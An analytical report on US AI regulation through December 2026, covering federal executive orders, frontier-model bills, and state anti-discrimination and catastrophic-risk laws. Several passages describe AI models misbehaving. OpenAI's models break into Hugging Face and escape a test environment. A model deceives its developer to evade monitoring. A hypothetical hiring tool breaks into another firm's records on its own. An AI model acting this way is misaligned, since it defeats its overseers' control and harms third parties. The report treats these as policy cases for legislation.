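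The federal government continued to address some AI risks after the reporting duties ended. In June 2025 it kept the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins *Winning the Race*, assigned CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and weapons. The plan also called for tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

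Deregulation reduced federal attention to social harms more than to catastrophic misuse. Officials told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. The remaining concern about bias was mostly that models might have a political slant. Catastrophic misuse stayed on the federal agenda because the security agencies had an interest in it, while efforts against discrimination lost White House support.

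None of this imposed binding requirements on companies. According to Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*, another executive order in December 2025 concerned federal efforts to override state AI laws.

### What 684 federal documents covered by January 2026

The September 2026 study by Hung and colleagues covers only documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The counts in the table come from the study's appendix.

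| Risk category | Brief mention | Detailed provisions | Total documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security of AI systems | 259 | 73 | 332 |
| Competitive dynamics | 210 | 41 | 251 |
| Privacy loss | 136 | 48 | 184 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 83 | 40 | 123 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 64 | 48 | 112 |
| Unfair discrimination | 50 | 37 | 87 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 28 | 10 | 38 |
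| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The totals match those in the main text, but the appendix prints the definition of fraud beside the label for cyberattacks and weapons, and vice versa. The number of documents covering mass harm is 112 if the labels are right and 160 if the definitions are right. Either way, mass harm ranks below privacy and above discrimination.

"Competitive dynamics" is also easy to misread. The category covers the danger that a race between companies or countries will lead developers to release unsafe systems, so a document that urges America to win the race should not count. A total of 251 documents with such warnings is surprisingly high for a government that mostly wanted to speed up AI development. The language model that the MIT AI Risk Initiative used to classify the documents tends to overcount, so it may have included some ordinary remarks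 about competition with China.

The coding deserves some caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document one for no mention of a risk, two for a few sentences without specific measures, or three for clear procedures. According to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that maintains the underlying archive, researchers chose this model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a fuller validation is still under way.

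The archive's scope also affects the results. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, explains what the archive covers. AGORA includes guidance that applies the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to AI but excludes the Act itself, even though the Act bans discrimination by algorithms as well as by managers. The counts therefore understate how much federal law protects people from discrimination. No comparable older law deals with AI that pursues its own goals, so the count for that risk omits less.

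Archivists also split the annual defence authorisation act, a huge law with scattered passages on AI, into separate documents. One defence act can add many entries, while Biden's order adds one or a few. This is probably part of why 415 of the 684 documents mention national security. It also weakens the inference that a security framing drew federal attention to misuse, because some of that apparent attention may result from how the archive divides its texts.

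The study gives bills that never came to a vote the same weight as laws in force. Most of its documents are therefore better evidence of what members of Congress and officials wanted to discuss than of what anyone was required to do. Hung and colleagues do not divide the counts by year, so the 38 texts on conflicting goals could come mostly from after ChatGPT's release or be spread evenly over the period. AGORA records when each bill was introduced, so other researchers could check.

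### Mythos and the June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the effect on Washington as a remarkable shift, most visible among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing national-security concerns about AI. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) calls this a sharp change from an approach that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China.

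Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a reduced version in private. This is one of the few known cases of a text on extreme risk changing shortly after an identifiable person objected, although BGR does not list the passages Trump removed.

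In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump opens with the familiar claim that American leadership comes from a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order directs the Treasury and two security agencies to design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then let the government review such models before release. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* points out that Trump expressly disclaimed any power to require a licence or permit.

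A threshold based on hacking made sense two months after Mythos, but it would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at designing pathogens, or one whose main fault was deceiving its developer. The order therefore addressed the danger that a model had just demonstrated, and the agencies in charge already dealt with that danger.

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration finished the review framework in August and declined to publish it. Completing the framework was the last step the June order required, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Only a select group of companies knows the details, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews are thorough.

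### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, pressure for binding rules grew. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for enforceable government standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for stronger state laws.

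The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, along with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause, which have spent decades on consumer protection and clean government. Their shared support for independent audits looks like the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas argued for in 2021, in which groups support the same policy for different reasons.

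Trump chose a voluntary agreement, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, prevent the models from hacking into other systems, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review progress. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement has no means of enforcement and that Trump still opposed legislation.

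At the same event, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that innovation and safety conflict. Nvidia sells chips to every signatory, so the claim serves its interests, but it also shows that safety had replaced individual rights as the concern to be reconciled with innovation. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would pursue misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

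Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials in 2016 had used "super-intelligent" to describe the machines in a dystopian scenario. That term is now part of the government's preferred name for the technology, and the change imposes no new duties on anyone.

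In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to decide what the government should do next. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first meeting the force commissioned a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to an announcement obtained by Gold (2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The agenda thus includes loss of control, but none of the three areas is about discrimination or privacy.

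The change since 2025 supports the explanation based on evidence more clearly than any other case so far. The president, his party and his dislike of regulation did not change between January and October 2026, but it became clear in that time that models could break into real systems. This evidence only led the White House to respond, however, and it still preferred voluntary measures after Mythos, Hugging Face and the change of name.

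### How the House draft weighed catastrophe against benefits

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft defines mitigation of catastrophic risk as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of each.

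This definition applies the old trade-off to a new kind of harm. Suppose a developer expects its model to bring $200 billion in benefits, and the worst disaster it could cause would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of that disaster is 1 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model is acceptable. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model is unacceptable. Nobody can currently tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one, whereas estimates of the benefits are easy to obtain. The definition also does not account for who benefits and who bears the risk.

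The federal draft had a narrower gap on loss of control. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, existing state laws count a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring as a critical incident, but the draft did not. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed up to then, but judged that overriding state laws would make it harmful on balance.

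In July the two sponsors introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes its main duties as independent audits and transparency reports, and the title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also mentions oversight, transparency, evaluation and reporting. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would give companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

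### Three proposals in December 2026

By 4 December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power or duty |
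|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or external use |

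The differences correspond to different views of where the danger lies. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement takes effect at release, which suits the risk of customers misusing a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before the developer's staff could use it. This is the right time to check for loss of control, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment rather than from a product.

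The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. The 2016 White House report had also described machines designing better machines, but treated the idea as speculation that should not drive policy.

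Senator Schiff made a similar comparison in September, calling rogue AI agents "science fiction come to life" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and Trump could veto any of them. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later. Only the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would apply almost immediately.

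Until then, federal oversight depends on the companies' cooperation. The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, under an accord that Trump described as morally binding.

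## Anti-discrimination and catastrophic-risk laws in US states

Congress has not passed a general law on AI, so most binding American AI rules come from states and cities. New York City and Colorado passed laws against biased decisions about individuals, and California and New York State later passed laws to prevent disasters involving frontier models. The two kinds of law place duties on different companies and cover different harms, even when they apply to the same software.

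### Five laws compared

| Law | Who has duties | What triggers them | Harm that counts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | Using software that largely decides who is hired or promoted | Unequal results by sex, race or ethnicity | City agency, up to $1,500 per violation per day |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024, repealed before it took effect | Developers and users of "high-risk" systems | AI is a substantial factor in a decision about a job, loan, home or similar matter | Discrimination | State attorney general |
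| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Attorney general, with penalties tied to the cost of training |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers, mainly those with annual revenue above $500 million | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
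| New York's RAISE Act, due in January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

States regulated particular uses of AI before legislators took up catastrophic risk. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) identifies five AI regulations that states enacted from 2019 to 2022. Two dealt with hiring, and the others with pretrial risk scores, insurance pricing and facial recognition. California's first bill on catastrophic harm came in early 2024, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

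### What New York City's bias audits measure

An employer covered by Local Law 144 must have an independent auditor test its hiring software every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software. The auditor calculates the rate at which the software selects people from each group, then divides each rate by the highest one. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

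New York City's Local Law 144 set no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 could comply by publishing that number, though it might then face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose 20 more women applied in the example but left the question about sex blank, and none advanced. The true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, or 33 percent, and the ratio would be 0.67, but the published ratio would still be 0.8. After accounting for applicants like these, Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below the federal benchmark.

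The law defines a covered tool narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The law does not apply to a recruiter who treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors. Earlier research cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that industry lobbying had influenced this definition and the decision to leave age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits.

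### Few audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants.

Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the definition, so these numbers do not prove that employers are breaking the law. A company with no audit may use no such tool, may have decided its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Employers with poor results also have a reason to conclude they are exempt, so the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. In the 13 distinct reports that the students found, 96 percent of the ratios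 were above 0.8.

The state comptroller's audit of December 2025, which DLA Piper summarises, called enforcement by the responsible city agency "ineffective". The agency had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached the right agency.

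The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale told employers in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the agency, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. In *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), the city council also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

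### How Colorado's act travelled, stalled and shrank

Colorado's 2024 act went much further on paper. Companies that built or used high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Those that used the systems also needed a risk-management programme and annual impact assessments.

Much of the approach came from Connecticut. State senator James Maroney had organised a working group where legislators from dozens of states compared definitions and drafts, with help from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. Maroney's own bill failed in spring 2024 after Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, but Robert Rodriguez, a member of the group, got a closely related bill through Colorado's legislature that same season. Legislators were therefore copying a text that no state had yet tried, as Canada and Brazil had when they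 copied the European proposal.

Workday, which sells hiring software, also promoted model language to legislators in several states. According to press reports in 2024, its version required impact assessments but covered only tools that were the "controlling factor" in a decision, so an employer could avoid the requirement by keeping a person nominally in charge. Colorado chose the broader test of a "substantial factor". A mild law can benefit a software company because it reassures customers and may prevent a stricter one. Workday was also defending a lawsuit by a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, who alleged that its screening tools discriminated.

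Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act with reservations. In a letter summarised in Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law With Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), he warned of complicated compliance and of a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation and competition. He asked legislators to revise the act before it took effect. In 2025 they could not agree on revisions and only postponed the act from February to June 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), a working group that included legislators and the offices of the governor and attorney general then ended the deadlock.

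On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, also sponsored by Rodriguez, which replaced the 2024 act before it had applied to anyone. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must instead tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, explain adverse results and keep records. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this approach to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives people rights over their credit files.

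*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the rewrite removed many safety and testing requirements. That loss matters particularly for discrimination, because bias usually becomes visible only when someone compares results for many people, as an impact assessment could have done. An explanation given to a rejected applicant covers only how the tool treated that person.

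Business groups want further changes. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to delay the new duties until at least twelve months after the state publishes the final rules (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The draft rules keep the start date of 1 January 2027. Enforcement may start later, because Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law in court. According to LawFuel, a stay blocks enforcement until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company will file only once the rules are final.

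Illinois took a simpler route by extending its human rights law, which already had an enforcement system, so legislators did not have to define a new category of high-risk AI. Since January 2026, the law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of such use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

### SB 1047 and the argument over its veto

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps develop and promote a bill. The centre had issued its one-sentence statement on extinction nine months earlier and was now backing a detailed policy.

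The bill would have required developers, before training a covered model, to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The bill also covered crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, so it addressed both loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

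Google, Meta, OpenAI and venture capital firms opposed California's SB 1047. They argued that safety rules for frontier models belonged in federal law, that developers could not foresee what customers would do, and that companies would stop publishing open models for fear of liability. The last argument had some force because developers cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, but the bill's shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. Critics also noted that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety and might profit from mandatory audits. Hendrycks gave up his stake.

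Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied that the leading companies had already voluntarily promised similar safety tests, and that developers spending more than $100 million to train a model could afford them. Anthropic proposed amendments and, after legislators adopted several, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. One amendment removed a planned agency, and another limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

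Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a threshold based on size could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

Newsom's first objection identifies a real weakness, but it is as much a reason to add other triggers as to veto the bill. His second applies the approach of the anti-discrimination laws to a danger that depends little on the setting. Newsom did not deny that catastrophe was possible, and he had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the preceding weeks, so the veto was not a general refusal to regulate. Both the lobbying and his stated reasons favored a veto, and the public record does not show which influenced him more.

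### What SB 53 dropped and New York copied

After the veto, Newsom appointed experts to advise on frontier models. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for employees who raise concerns. Wiener rebuilt his bill around those ideas, and Newsom signed it as SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Unlike SB 1047, it has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model and no compulsory outside audit. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed up to $100 million for a first violation that harmed people or property, if the model's training used $1 billion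 of computing.

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a release ban like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language from California's law. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers. The governors of both states replaced a prohibition with disclosure requirements, much as Polis did with Colorado's anti-discrimination act.

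Legislators have since become more organised about copying each other's bills. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reported that Democrats from several states use a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators" to share and adapt bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying. Political action committees that favour lighter rules were spending record amounts against state candidates who wanted tougher ones.

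### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a department store in New York City buys software that ranks CVs. A small supplier built the software on a frontier model from a large Californian developer, and the store interviews only the top-ranked applicants.

Local Law 144 places its duties on the store, as the employer. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), makes the employer responsible for the bias audit, even though the supplier knows more about the software. SB 53 requires the model's developer to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon, but it imposes no duties related to hiring, such as checking whether the model prefers men's CVs.

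| What happens | Duties under hiring laws | Duties under frontier-model laws |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks women below equally qualified men | The store must have the tool audited and publish the ratio | None |
| The tool ranks older applicants lower | None under Local Law 144, though age discrimination is illegal | None |
| Another customer uses the same model to plan a biological attack | None | The developer must have a published plan for this risk |
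| The model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | None | The developer must report it if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| The tool breaks into another company's records on its own, costing it $50 million | None | Probably none, if nobody is injured and the developer is not deceived |

From 2027, Colorado's AI law will let a rejected applicant ask for an explanation and a human review, and the supplier of the AI product will have to document it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the developer of the underlying model is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. A company that sells a general-purpose model for no particular use is therefore mostly outside the law, as OpenAI would have been under the European Commission's 2021 proposal.

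Neither family of laws covers the break-in in the last row. It is a small case of loss of control, but it involves no discrimination and causes far less than $1 billion in damage. The victim could still sue, and computer-crime law might apply to a person who intended the intrusion. The real break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models raises a similar question, since it injured no one. Whether SB 53 required a report would depend largely on whether the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

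Neither family of laws addresses harm that builds up across many employers. If thousands of companies use the same model to rank applicants, and it gives lower scores to anyone with a two-year gap in employment, those people may be unable to find work anywhere. Each employer could still pass its audit, because the audit doesn't compare people with and without gaps.

### What state legislators respond to

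In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff (who also coded the federal documents of 2016 to 2020) and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested whether the way someone describes AI affects how much attention legislators pay to it. With an AI think tank, they emailed webinar invitations to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports the results.

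The researchers randomly assigned six versions of the email. Each version contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about rivalry with China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded who clicked on a link, registered or attended.

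Compared with the background-only emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Legislators were equally interested in ethics and competition, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this held for both parties. Offices in states without AI legislation responded more, as did those in well-resourced legislatures.

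This experiment is unusually good evidence because random assignment rules out most other explanations and the subjects were real legislative offices. It counts against the idea that officials will listen only to arguments about growth. But a click is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, and an assistant may have made it. The emails also went out before ChatGPT was released, and none of the messages described warned of catastrophe. The experiment compared the two sides of the innovation-versus-rights framing, so it cannot show how legislators would have reacted to arguments outside it.

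A follow-up survey has the same limitation. Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators whether AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks manageable, or whether its social and ethical risks are a major concern. Of the 129 who took part, 73 percent chose the second view, with little difference between the parties. Only about 2 percent of those invited responded, and they may have cared more about AI than other legislators did.

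Case studies from the same research help explain why disclosure rules spread. Legislators could agree on disclosure more easily than on fairness, partly because it did not revive an older dispute about race. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed that courts use only risk-scoring tools shown to be free of bias. Opponents disputed that the bias existed, and the sponsor dropped the requirement but kept public access to the tools' data and documents. The bill then passed unanimously. In Illinois, legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI analysed their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making employers report applicants' race.

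*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risks, including extinction, on 1,063 members of the public. Existential risk was the least effective theme at mobilising people, and jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers belong to organisations that campaign or advise on AI, and they wanted to find messages that work. Many people worried about extinction would have hoped for a different result. The finding does not explain SB 1047, which had expert sponsors and did not need a mass movement to reach the governor's desk.

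### Federal attempts to override state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

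Trump argued in his order that a ban on discriminatory results may force a model to give less truthful answers, which would deceive consumers. This argument applies poorly to New York City's law, which requires employers to publish numbers but not to change anything. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the act at the centre of the dispute. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. None of these federal moves was a statute, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had kept passing AI laws.

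Congress can override state laws, and its proposals threaten the catastrophic-risk laws more than the anti-discrimination laws. A House draft in June would have overridden state rules for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53. It would not affect general laws or rules for companies that use AI, so most anti-discrimination rules would survive.

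*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate held in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that inconsistent rules burden small firms most. He gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that states can try different approaches and that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But his own bill, which he withdrew earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce, would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

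In November Representative Lori Trahan proposed a compromise for the FRONTIER Act called "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. This test is easy to apply to a reporting deadline, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. It would be harder to apply if a state required outside audits but had weaker reporting rules than the federal law, because someone would have to decide which law was more protective overall.
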